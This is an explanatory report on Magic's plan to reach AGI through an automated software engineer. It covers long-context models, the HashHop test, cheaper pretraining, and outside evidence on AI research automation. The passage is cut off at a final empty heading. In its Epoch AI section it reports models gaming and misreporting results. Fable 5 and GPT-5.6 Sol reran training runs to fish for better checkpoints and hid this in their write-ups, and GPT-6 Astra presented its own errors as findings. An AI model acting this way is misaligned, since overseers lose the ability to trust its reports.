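# Magic's plan to reach AGI by automating software engineering

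## Magic and its stated plan

Magic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that trains large language models to write software. Eric Steinberger and Sebastian De Ro founded it in 2022. Magic wants to build a model that can do a software engineer's whole job, then use it for AI research to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. It expects this automated research to also show how to make such systems safe. By early December 2026 Magic had published research updates, a benchmark and a safety policy, but it had not released the model. Most of what outsiders know about its work comes from the company or its investors.

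### Terms

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, its first and largest training stage, it learns to predict the next token across a huge collection of text and code. Developers then usually apply reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior led to a reward, such as writing a program that passes its tests.

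A model's context window is the maximum amount of text it can take into account at once, measured in tokens. A file that does not fit in the window has no effect on the answer unless the model learned its contents in training. Inference-time compute is the computation a model uses while working on a task, rather than during training. Developers can increase it by letting the model write out long reasoning before it answers, or by running many attempts and keeping the best one.

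Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. AGI is harder to define, and Magic gives no exact test for it. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines it as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, measured with tests adapted from human psychology across ten areas such as reasoning and memory. Steinberger has used the term more loosely, for something "everyone would agree is AGI", and has acknowledged that such a system might still fail at the hardest problems in mathematics. Magic has more recently also written about "superhuman coding agents" and "aligned superintelligence", which are higher standards than matching a well-educated adult.

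### The company

Steinberger, the chief executive, grew up in Vienna and took up AI at 14. The fullest account of his thinking is a 2024 podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *Founder Eric Steinberger on Magic's Counterintuitive Approach to Pursuing AGI*. Sequoia is an investor in Magic, and the interviewer, Sonya Huang, said on the podcast that Magic's results on long contexts led the firm to invest. The conversation is friendly throughout and gives good evidence of what Magic intends, but only weak evidence that the plan will work.

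In the interview, Steinberger described his early research on RL for games of hidden information, such as poker. That work led to a part-time job at FAIR, Facebook's AI research lab, alongside Noam Brown. He then started ClimateScience, a volunteer-run charity, and handed it over after concluding that AGI was much less than 20 years away. He started Magic because he thought combining RL with language models might produce a system that was both general and good at reasoning. RL had produced systems that reasoned well in narrow domains, while language models were general but reasoned poorly.

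Magic raised $23 million in February 2023, according to PYMNTS's *Ex-Google CEO Schmidt Joins Magic's $320 Million Raise to Develop AI Coding*, and $117 million a year later, according to McKay's *Magic Secures $320M Funding, Partners with Google Cloud for AI Supercomputers*. In August 2024 it announced another $320 million from existing investors and new ones including former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, Jane Street, Sequoia and Atlassian. An archived copy of that announcement, *100M Token Context Windows* (2024), puts the total raised at $515 million. PYMNTS and McKay both reported $465 million at the time, so Magic probably revised the number after publication. The three rounds add up to $460 million, which is closer to the lower total.

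No later funding round has a reliable source. The jobs site Simplify's profile *Magical Labs* puts total funding at $768 million by October 2026, but no news report or investor announcement has confirmed that figure.

At the time of its August 2024 announcement, Magic had 23 people and 8,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The small staff was partly a choice. Steinberger told Sequoia Capital that about 20 people was the right number for work on the models, and that he did not expect it to grow beyond the tens. He also said that scaling the team had been one of his biggest weaknesses, and that he would double the team if that doubled the speed. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes Magic as probably the smallest team in the world training models with a trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

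### The argument in four steps

Magic's job advertisements, including *Member of Technical Staff, Evals* and *Research Engineer*, open with its mission, which is to build safe AGI that speeds up progress on the world's most important problems. Magic believes the most promising path is to automate research and the writing of code in order to improve models and "solve alignment more reliably than humans can alone". Its website had nearly the same sentence in August 2024, when PYMNTS quoted it. Another advertisement, *Product Engineer*, described a more modest product, an AI pair programmer that feels like a colleague, but also gave "aligned, superhuman AI" as the larger aim.

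In the Sequoia Capital interview, Steinberger explained why a company that wants AGI should begin with software, which the mission statement does not. He said Magic was trying to automate software engineering, and "a subset of that is a model that can build AGI". His reasoning was that a great software engineer should be able to do everyone's job at Magic, and Magic's job is to build AGI. He called such a model the "minimum viable AGI", after the minimum viable product that a start-up ships first, "because then it creates everything else". For the same reason, he had no interest in training even a very good video generator if models would soon be able to write their own successors.

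Put in order, the plan has four steps:

1. A small laboratory can build a reliable automated software engineer, a model that takes a goal in plain words and delivers working software that nobody needs to check line by line.
2. Such a model can do every job at an AI laboratory, including that of an automated AI researcher, which chooses, runs and interprets experiments without a person directing each step.
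3. Many copies of it would improve models without waiting for people, until they reach AGI.
4. The same copies would solve alignment more reliably than people could alone.

The whole plan depends on the first step, and Steinberger set a very high standard for it. Huang mentioned a system that had just solved 14 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real problems in open-source software. Steinberger replied that he did not care about 14 percent and was unsure that 80 or 90 would be enough. "I think you need 99," he said, because at 96 percent he would still not trust the result without reading the code. He saw a product whose output users have to review as a different kind of product from one whose output they can simply accept. He compared the problem to self-driving cars, where the last few failures are the hardest to remove. In its 2024 announcement, Magic described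 the goal as spending $100 and ten minutes to get a reliable, finished feature.

Magic's plan depends on AGI being cheap enough for a small laboratory to afford. Steinberger's rivals could spend far more than he could ever raise, but he argued that this matters little if AGI costs much less than they have, because once a company has enough hardware, more of it "won't get you there substantially sooner". He put the price well under $100 billion and accepted that Magic would not have the money if he was wrong. He also thought that Magic had to train its own models, because a competitor renting it a model could raise the price, launch the same product and undercut it.

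The argument's move from engineer to researcher depends on what the word "engineer" covers. Most work at an AI laboratory ends in code, but someone also has to decide which experiments are worth running. In the same interview, Steinberger described the best research ideas as mostly a synthesis of existing work, with some unprecedented "leaps". He admired Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer design behind most language models, for his knack for knowing in advance what would work. A model could write flawless code to order without having any of that judgement. If "software engineer" includes the judgement, the subset argument holds almost by definition, but achieving step 1 becomes harder. Otherwise, step 2 needs evidence of its own.

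A laboratory with one good automated researcher could work much faster by running many copies of it. Steinberger imagined putting the company's coming week of work into a computer and pressing "yes" on the "money button" to run it, so that progress "isn't bottlenecked by human resources". Chips would still limit progress, since every copy and every experiment needs them. He did not think automation was strictly necessary, and said that existing ideas would very likely lead to AGI at some point even if research stopped. On that view, automated research would make AGI turn out better and, as the plan mainly claims, come sooner.

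The plan was least detailed on alignment. Steinberger said that if he had a Noam Shazeer on his computer, he could start a million of them "and maybe alignment would just be solved". He immediately added that he was "simplifying a ton" and being very idealistic, and offered to spend the whole podcast on scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check, but the interview moved on. Magic has since acquired an alignment team, which it mentions in a late 2026 job advertisement, *Member of Technical Staff, Security Engineer*. The company warns in the advertisement that better security could mask the risks of misaligned superintelligence "if progress on alignment doesn't keep pace". The last two steps of the plan therefore have to happen together, because copies that improved models quickly and alignment slowly would increase the danger.

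Steinberger said all of this was a "very small number" of years away, certainly "way less" than ten, but gave no specific date. He advised Huang to multiply his estimates by one and a half or two.

### How the recipe changed

One of the two parts of Magic's technical case in August 2024 was a long context window. Magic argued that a model can learn from its training or from the context it is given, and that training had dominated only because contexts were short. The company had trained a model called LTM-2-mini (LTM stands for Long-Term Memory) to work with 100 million tokens, roughly ten million lines of code or 750 novels. A context window that size could hold a customer's entire codebase, documentation and libraries, including material that was never on the public internet. Magic's evidence for the window's size came mainly from HashHop, a retrieval test it designed.

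The other part was inference-time compute, which Magic called "the next frontier in AI". In the Sequoia Capital interview, Steinberger said that reliability over long tasks in any domain was still unsolved and was "probably the last big problem". He thought the answer was to use up to a million times the usual computation on the tokens that mattered most, but he knew of no successful public recipe for doing so. He said the company had taken a while to figure out how to train very large models, and he seemed to regard that problem as mostly solved.

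Magic wrote in the August announcement that it was training a large LTM-2 model on its new supercomputer, but no such model appeared. In its update of 8 September 2026, Magic explained that it had trained a small model designed for very long contexts in late 2024, and that its first attempts to scale up pretraining "kept blowing up in a wide variety of ways". The company does not say whether LTM-2 was one of the failed attempts, though the dates suggest it was. The engineers then worked on getting training runs to converge smoothly, using low-precision arithmetic without harming quality, and finding rules for adjusting settings as models grow. They also spent a long time looking for bugs. Magic dates the second version of its pretraining recipe to late 2024, the third to early 2026, and the fourth and fifth to July and September 2026.

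Once it had a working recipe, Magic restated its plan. It now believes that pretraining, agentic RL and long context are "sufficient to build superhuman coding agents and ...". Agentic RL is reinforcement learning in which the model acts over many steps, for example by editing files, running programs and responding to the results. The plan now centres on pretraining with less computation, and Magic reports that its recipe needs less than a tenth of the computation used for the leading open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Magic aims to build the best model "for coding and autonomous AI R&D" and deliberately gives less weight to subjects such as local news and sport.

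The new list of sufficient ingredients omits inference-time compute, but this may be a smaller change than it looks. RL of this kind usually teaches a model to reason at length before it answers, which itself uses inference-time compute, and Magic's own short RL run on mathematics problems gave the model up to 16,000 tokens for reasoning. The company's job advertisements still listed inference-time compute as a fourth ingredient in late 2026. Steinberger had also summed up the recipe in 2024 as efficient language models with a giant context and RL on top, which is close to the 2026 version. The ingredients have stayed much the same, but Magic has changed its view of which parts are hard.

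In 2024, Magic used long context chiefly to show the model a whole codebase. It now also wants agents that keep learning after deployment by holding their experience in the context window. That would address a weakness that *A Definition of AGI* found in the models of 2025, which were strong on knowledge but very poor at storing new long-term memories. Magic describes its pretraining and long-context work as mature and puts RL on long tasks next. It says it is still working on two problems there: exploration, or getting the model to try approaches it otherwise wouldn't, and credit assignment, or working out which of many actions earned the final reward. Both bear directly on reliability, which Steinberger called the last big problem in 2024.

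### What Magic has released

The public can use very little of this. Magic has released HashHop as open-source code and published a safety policy, the AGI Readiness Policy, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists among twelve such policies from AI developers. Magic never opened LTM-2-mini to outside users, and in August 2024 it acknowledged that a separate code-editing prototype, far smaller than the leading models, did not yet write code well enough. *Reverse Engineering a $500M Mystery*, an outside developer's later attempt to reconstruct Magic's method, reports that no product, programming interface or research papers followed that announcement.

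The September 2026 update ended Magic's silence about its research but gave people outside the company nothing new to try. Magic wrote that it looked forward "to releasing the thing", but gave no date. It also promised a new version of its AGI Readiness Policy, which would cover the conditions for deployment, safety requirements during RL training and its approach to alignment research. Neither the model nor the revised policy had appeared by early December. On 1 December, the catalogue LLM Reference still listed LTM-2-mini, from August 2024, as Magic's latest model.

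## The technical means: long context, inference-time compute and cheaper pretraining

Magic's first step, a reliable automated software engineer, depends on a model that can take in a whole project, work for a long time without failing, and be trained on a small company's budget. Magic has published detailed measurements of its pretraining and some of its long-context work, but almost nothing on reliability over long tasks, which Steinberger considered the hardest part.

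### A whole codebase in view

Changing a large program often requires information from distant parts of the code, such as where a variable gets its value or how a private library behaves. Training on public code doesn't cover private code, and a model retains the public code imperfectly. Magic contrasted this "fuzzy memorization" with text in the context window, which the model can access directly.

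In 2024, Magic demonstrated a small prototype on two tasks. Given only the codebase and the chat, the prototype built a calculator using an interface framework supplied only in its context. It also added a password strength meter to Documenso, an open-source program, from a written description and without human help. Magic acknowledged that this description was more specific than a real one would probably be.

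The main obstacle to very long contexts was memory. In the transformer design behind most language models, the model stores a "key" and a "value" for each token in every layer, so that it can refer back to that token later. This store, the KV cache, grows in proportion to the context. Magic worked out its size for Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta:

126 layers × 8 key-value groups × 128 numbers × 2 (key and value) × 2 bytes = 516,096 bytes per token

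For 100 million tokens this comes to 51.6 terabytes, which Magic rounded down to 51. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one user's context would fill 638 chips. Magic reported that LTM-2-mini needed a small fraction of one H100 for the same context, and about a thousandth of the attention computation for each token it generated. Magic never explained the mechanism, so outsiders cannot check either figure.

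In 2024 this was far ahead of what other companies offered. Google's Gemini models had handled 2 million tokens, or 10 million in some tests, according to The Decoder's *LTM-2-mini sets new record for AI context processing*. Other developers have since cut memory use sharply. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes models with one-million-token windows released by the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the main cache of a later model was reduced to 890 bytes per token. At that rate, 100 million tokens would take 89 gigabytes, slightly more than one H100 holds. The later model is also limited to one million tokens, and DeepSeek has not shown that the design would work at a hundred times that length. Still, memory is probably no longer the main barrier to a window as long as Magic's.

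### What HashHop measures

A long context window is only useful if the model can find information in it. In the usual test, called needle in a haystack, evaluators hide an odd sentence in a long text and ask the model to retrieve it. In Magic's example, the sentence is about two people having coffee and the text is a novel about whales. A model can pass by retaining whatever looks out of place and discarding the rest.

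Magic designed HashHop to remove that shortcut. It fills the context with pairs of random strings, or hashes, in shuffled order. A tiny version might contain these three pairs:

- mB2 → r4L
- x9K → qT7
- qT7 → mB2

Given x9K, the model has to make three hops and answer qT7, mB2, r4L. It cannot compress random strings or guess which ones it will need, so it has to store them all. The hops imitate code in which one variable gets its value from another, which comes from an imported library. Writing out every intermediate string is a simple form of chain of thought, in which a model works step by step in text before answering. In a harder version, the model has to go directly from x9K to r4L.

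Magic reported that, with chain of thought, recall over one to six hops was 100 percent at every length up to 32 million tokens, 95 percent at 50 million, and between 85 and 95 percent at 100 million. Without chain of thought, two-hop recall was 80 percent at 100 million tokens, and performance was worse at three or more hops.

These results are good evidence of recall but weak evidence that the model could understand a codebase. Magic had trained the model on hashes, and every question in the test has an exact key to look up. *Reverse Engineering a $500M Mystery* reports reaching 100 percent at up to 10 million tokens with about 300 lines of Python that treated each hash as a single token and looked up its partner, so a program can pass the test without understanding anything. Understanding code includes noticing, for example, that two functions make conflicting assumptions, even when they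 share no name that a lookup could match.

HashHop also tests the model's use of only a small part of what it has stored, because a six-hop answer depends on six pairs, however long the context is. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on tasks where the answer depends on nearly every line of the input, or on nearly every pair of entries. GPT-5 scored 44 percent on the first kind with 131,000 tokens of input, and close to zero on the second with only 32,000. Both inputs fit easily in its 272,000-token window. Magic published no result for LTM-2-mini on tasks like these.

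### Searching instead of reading everything

Most coding agents keep the project in files and open what they need. The agent in *PRO-LONG* (2026), for instance, has up to about 250,000 tokens in its context window and uses tools to reach everything else. When the window fills up, many agents summarise their work so far and continue from the summary. This is called compaction, and it works only if the agent never needs the details left out of the summary.

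Zhang and colleagues proposed a method that avoids this problem. They store the whole input as a variable in a Python session and tell the model little more than the input's length. The model then writes code to search the input, cut it into pieces and call a language model on as many pieces as necessary. It also keeps the intermediate results as variables, so they do not fill its context window. The table shows GPT-5's percentage scores on its own, with compaction, and with this recursive method using one level of calls.

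| Task | Input length in tokens | GPT-5 alone | With compaction | Recursive method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about codebases | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 |
| Questions across 1,000 documents | 6 to 11 million | 0.0 | 70.5 | 91.3 |
| Using nearly every line | 131,000 | 44.0 | 46.0 | 56.0 |
| Using nearly every pair of entries | 32,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 58.0 |

Some of the inputs in the first two rows were too long for GPT-5 alone. On the document task, the recursive method cost an average of $0.99 per question. Zhang and colleagues estimated that feeding all the documents to the cheaper GPT-5-mini would have cost between $1.50 and $2.75. OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, did slightly better than the recursive method on documents and codebases once it had the input in a file, so file access may be enough for finding things. Recursion helped most when the answer depended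 on almost all of the input.

Search also has weaknesses. *ContextBench* (2026) compared five open-source coding agents and found that all of them had trouble retrieving the right context. Basic shell commands recovered much of the code the agents needed, while more elaborate methods sometimes did worse. Compressing the code can also cause errors. In an example from *Skip the Compressor* (2026), a model working from compressed code tried to rewrite a line that did not exist in the real file.

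The best remaining argument for Magic's approach is that an agent can miss a file it has no reason to open, while a model given the whole project at least has that file in its context. To show that this matters in practice, Magic would have to compare the two approaches on real programming tasks, which it has not done publicly.

### Reliability over long tasks

Steinberger called reliability over long tasks "the last big problem" because small error rates add up. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time would finish a 100-step task correctly only about 37 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), assuming that errors are independent and any one of them ruins the result. To reach 99 percent on the whole task, Steinberger's standard for code that nobody reviews, it would have to get about 99.99 percent of the steps right.

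The calculation is too pessimistic for an agent that can check its work. If tests catch nine errors out of ten and the model fixes those, only 0.1 percent of steps leave a lasting error, and the chance of finishing rises to about 90 percent.

In the Sequoia Capital interview, Steinberger argued for using extra computation on the difficult parts of a task. He said that people do not write a proof or a large program one token at a time without stopping to think, and that RL systems had long used extra computation in this way. He also expected it to save money, and said he would rather spend $1 billion on pretraining and a little more on inference than $10 billion on pretraining.

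The simplest method he mentioned was best-of-N, in which a model makes N attempts and submits the best one. He called it "not terrible" if N is large enough. Its value depends on having a verifier, something that can tell a right answer from a wrong one. If a model solves a task 30 percent of the time, ten independent attempts have a 97 percent chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of including at least one success, which a perfect verifier would pick out. Without a verifier, choosing one of the ten at random succeeds 30 percent of the time, the same as making one attempt.

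Most real verifiers fall in between. Suppose a test suite accepts every correct program but also one in ten wrong ones. With ten attempts, choosing at random among the accepted programs succeeds about 80 percent of the time. A thousand attempts would raise this only to 81 percent, because about a fifth of the accepted programs would still be wrong. Beyond a certain point, improving the tests helps more than adding attempts.

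This method suits software better than most other work, since compilers and tests can reject many bad programs with little compute. But a test suite covers only the behaviour that someone thought to test, and much of alignment research has no comparable check. Magic's one published result of this kind is in mathematics, where answers are easy to verify. Its model solved over 90 percent of the problems from AIME 2026, an American mathematics competition, on a single attempt, and solved every problem at least once in 16 attempts.

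Extra computation does not help on every task, either. Zhang and colleagues also tested their recursive method on a benchmark of long chains of connected problems. It raised the overall score of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 38.7 to 50.6 percent, with large gains in logic and chess. However, the model's mathematics score fell from 26.0 to 5.6 percent. Hints on how to divide the problems raised the mathematics score to 32.0 percent. Magic has not reported how reliably its own model completes long software tasks.

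### Cheaper pretraining

Of the three methods, Magic has given the most evidence for its pretraining, in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026). After its failed scale-ups, the company tested each change by training three models across a hundredfold range of compute. Many tricks that improved tiny models did nothing for large ones, so it kept a change only if the trend suggested the change would help at full scale. The final gain came from tens of changes to the architecture, optimizer, training objective and data.

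Magic compared models by bits per byte on text it had excluded from its training data. A model that gives probability *p* to the next piece of text needs −log₂ *p* bits to encode it, so better predictions need fewer bits. Dividing the total bits by the number of bytes allows comparison between models that split text into different tokens. Uncompressed text takes eight bits per byte, so a score of 0.202 means the model could compress code to about a fortieth of its original size.

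| Held-out text | DeepSeek V4 Pro Base | Magic's $0.5 million run | Magic's $4 million run | Compute advantage over DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private code | 0.202 | 0.202 | 0.194 | 48 times |
| Recent research papers | 0.404 | 0.407 | 0.383 | 45 times |
| Worked mathematics solutions | 0.678 | 0.647 | 0.587 | 127 times |

The last column gives Magic's estimate of how much less compute it needs to equal DeepSeek's score, based on a curve fitted to its runs. The larger run also beat the other open base models that Magic tested, Kimi K2 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, on all three kinds of text. Magic projected that a model this good would cost more than $100 million with DeepSeek's recipe.

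Magic estimated training compute as six times active parameters times training tokens. DeepSeek V4 Pro has about 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, which gives 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations. Magic's $4 million run used 1.6 × 10²⁴, about a sixth as many. For its own models, Magic gave only the compute totals, not the parameter and token counts.

The dollar figures cover single training runs and leave out the research that led to them. The four model generations in Magic's compute table, from V2 to the larger V5 run, took about 8.1 × 10²⁴ operations in total, not far below DeepSeek V4 Pro's final run. DeepSeek's figure also leaves out its earlier experiments, so the comparison is fair in that respect, but $4 million is much less than Magic spent to develop this model.

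To make the test fairer, Magic used code from its own codebase and from private codebases acquired from start-ups, and removed documents that closely matched its training data. It could not screen for matches with its rivals' training data, but any overlap there would have helped the rivals. The inference company Fireworks checked the open models' scores, but no outsider has checked the scores of Magic's own models.

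Part of the advantage comes from specialisation. Magic needed 120 times less compute than DeepSeek to reach the same score on computer science papers, but only 21 times less on mathematics papers and 29 times less on physics papers. This fits Magic's decision to favour coding and AI research over subjects such as local news. Because the advantage varies by subject, no single multiplier describes the whole model.

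Magic could not compare its recipe with those of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which do not release their base models. Open-weight models are also improving. DeepSeek reported that the base version of V4.1-Flash, released the same month as Magic's update, roughly matches V4 Pro Base in knowledge, reasoning and coding with a quarter of the active parameters. By Magic's formula, training it took a little under half as much compute as training V4 Pro Base.

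Magic also gave its model a short RL run and tested it on 400 private competition problems. The model scored 72 percent, against 100 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 98 for Claude 5.1, 75 for Kimi K3 and 65 for the finished DeepSeek V4 Pro. Magic presumes the other models had orders of magnitude more RL, which would make 72 percent a strong result for so little training.

### What text prediction leaves out

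Two months after Magic's update, a debate began about how much a model's skill at predicting text shows about its abilities. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that most AI methods draw on intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) proposed using perplexity, a measure closely related to bits per byte, to compare developers' models and help set shared safety limits.

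Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disagreed with basing limits on pretraining loss. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) calls it "an excellent research tool" that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but points out that it doesn't account for RL. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, gives Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. Kaplan also warned that developers could make their loss look worse without weakening the model, and that limiting pretraining would push them towards RL, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment.

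Kaplan was writing about safety limits, but the first objection also applies to Magic's results, and Magic's data support it. The $0.5 million model equalled DeepSeek V4 Pro Base on code and beat it on mathematics, but after the short RL run it solved only 31 percent of the competition problems, less than half of the finished DeepSeek model's score. Nemotron predicted mathematics solutions better than DeepSeek but solved only 27 percent, which Magic attributes to weaker training after pretraining. Pretraining clearly matters too, since the $4 million model solved 72 percent, compared with 31 percent for the $0.5 million model.

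Outside estimates suggest that pretraining accounts for perhaps half of recent progress. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) found that open-weight reasoning models that predicted text equally well still became more capable over time, about half as fast as the best open-weight models overall. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concluded from OpenAI's figures that the company's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely after pretraining, although pretraining has since begun to improve again. Magic has made pretraining much cheaper, but it still has to show that it can do the RL on long tasks that turns a model that predicts text well into a capable software engineer.

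### The bet on "sufficient" compute

Steinberger's case for competing with richer companies depends on needing only "sufficient" hardware. He expected that once several companies had AGI, each could raise more money because of it, so starting with half as much hardware would not matter much. He presented this as a bet with good enough odds to justify competing, and thought investors might earn a better return from sufficient funding than from unlimited funding.

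The September results make the bet more plausible by lowering the cost of a good base model, but they do not show how much compute is enough. Magic's scores kept improving with ten times the compute, so a richer lab with an equally good recipe could still train a better model. Long RL runs and inference also need chips, as would any automated researcher's experiments.

Cognition, a rival coding company, has tried a cheaper approach that skips pretraining. *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) describes a model built by adding more RL to the open-weight Kimi K3. This avoids the danger that led Steinberger to insist on training his own models, since no supplier can raise the price of weights a company already has. SWE-2 scored 50.0 percent on FrontierCode, Cognition's own coding benchmark, close to Claude Fable 5.1's 50.9 and GPT-6 Astra's 53.3.

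SWE-2 scored 27.3 percent on Terminal-Bench 4, a harder set of tasks, far below GPT-6 Astra's 57.9 percent. DeepSeek found a similar gap with V4.1-Flash on these tasks, which it says require expert knowledge. Magic's costly decision to do its own pretraining would be justified if its model did much better on them than models built on open weights, but the company has not yet published a score on any coding benchmark.

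## From software engineer to AI researcher to AGI

A reliable automated software engineer would complete only the first step of Magic's plan. The next two steps assume that such a model could also do AI research, and that many copies of it would keep improving models until they reached AGI. There is much more evidence on both assumptions now than when Steinberger described the plan in 2024, though nearly all of it concerns other companies' models.

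### Engineering, research and general competence

Writing code to a specification means reaching a goal that someone else has set and can check. One example is writing a GPU kernel, a small program that runs a calculation efficiently on a graphics chip. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reported that the company's Fable model wrote a kernel 18.7 times faster than an optimised baseline, compared with 14.4 times for the best earlier attempt he listed (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*). A kernel has to produce the right numbers, and a faster one is better, so the model did not have to decide what would count as success.

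Running a research programme means choosing the question, designing the experiments and judging the results, all of which may be harder than writing the code. A researcher might suspect that models learn too little from their failed attempts, invent a training method to fix that, choose a fair baseline, and work out whether a small gain is real or noise.

AGI would also need general competence at tasks outside computing, such as designing a building or editing a video. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results on real freelance projects, most of them in fields like architecture, animation and graphic design. Human judges rated Fable 5's work at least as good as a paid professional's on 15.8 percent of projects, compared with 2.5 percent for the best agent when the benchmark came out.

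Steinberger's argument that building AGI is a "subset" of software engineering holds only if research at a laboratory is mostly engineering. Magic's history is some of the best evidence that it is. Its pretraining gains came from tens of separate changes, each of which had to improve a measurable score, and from a long search for bugs. A very good automated engineer could do much of this work. Steinberger also told Sequoia Capital that many of Magic's best ideas worked only because he could combine them with something he had read in another paper. A model trained on most of the published literature ought to be good at combining ideas in this way.

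The same interview contains the best argument against the claim. When asked what made Noam Brown a great researcher, Steinberger first said that Brown picked the right problems, then added that he made bets before they were obviously right. A model can't use a test suite to decide which problem deserves the next six months. Magic seems to agree, since it told potential recruits in its September update that one person "with strong judgement" has never been able to have more impact.

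Even a perfect coder would speed up research by only a limited amount. Kwa, a METR researcher, analysed Anthropic's figures on its own productivity with a model in which work other than coding can be a strict bottleneck. If coding takes up a share *c* of the work and becomes instantaneous, output can rise by a factor of at most 1/(1 − *c*). Output could therefore at most double if coding was half the work, or rise tenfold if it was nine-tenths. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions, but the calculation shows that the subset argument holds only if research involves almost no work besides coding or the model can do the other work too.

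### How long models can work alone

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how independently they can work by their time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, evaluators estimate how long a human expert needs for each task, then fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from that time. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

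*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. These models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation. In January, METR (2026) had estimated a doubling time of about 4.3 months (131 days) for the period since 2023.

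The trend is more certain than any single horizon. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) noted that METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks at the time, and had often guessed how long people would need for them. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than a tenfold increase from 30 minutes to five hours.

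A 50 percent success rate is also far below Steinberger's standard of 99 percent. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons estimated from METR's measure with data from real work inside OpenAI and Google, using an 80 percent success rate. The METR-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's figures imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. The ratios are rough because Naam converted scores on a general index of capability into time horizons, but a gap that large suggests that ordinary work at a laboratory is much harder for models than well-defined test tasks.

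METR has also tested models on tasks that depend on judgement. It asked them to design new AI evaluations, which is part of its own research, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, and nobody can quickly check whether a new research direction is good. However, Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score.

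### Whole research projects

The research group Epoch AI has tested something closer to Magic's second step. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe an experiment in which Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a training technique. The agents had no internet access and had to do everything themselves, from the first idea to the final analysis. The researchers compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

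Neither came close to matching the human method. On a generous reading, Sol's technique achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. Owen and Bye put the figure at 15 percent after correcting for the slowdown and excluding improvements that came from luck. Fable 5's technique did not help.

Both models also reran nearly identical training runs so that random variation would make their methods look better. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. A lab that used these models as researchers would have to check every result, which is the work Steinberger wants to eliminate.

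Owen and Bye then looked at newer models that had probably seen the human paper in training. GPT-6 Astra, the best of them, based its method on a partial copy of the published one and still fell short. This result fits neither side of the argument about judgement well. If models lacked only good ideas, giving them the idea should have been enough. They apparently also lacked some of the engineering skill, so even the first step of Magic's plan was incomplete for this kind of work. The experiment covers just one invention, though, and Owen and Bye think models would have done far worse a year earlier.

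Epoch AI has also tested models on its own everyday work, such as planning research projects and designing charts. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models met 65 percent of the requirements Epoch would apply to an employee, and that a person would have had to reject or revise the work on every task. In one pilot experiment, the code ran as intended, but GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then wrongly presented those failures as an important finding about the models.

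The problem persisted in newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's general index of capability. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This matters because Magic is interested in making many attempts and keeping the best, and a model that judges research poorly would often keep the wrong one.

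### Faster research with people still in charge

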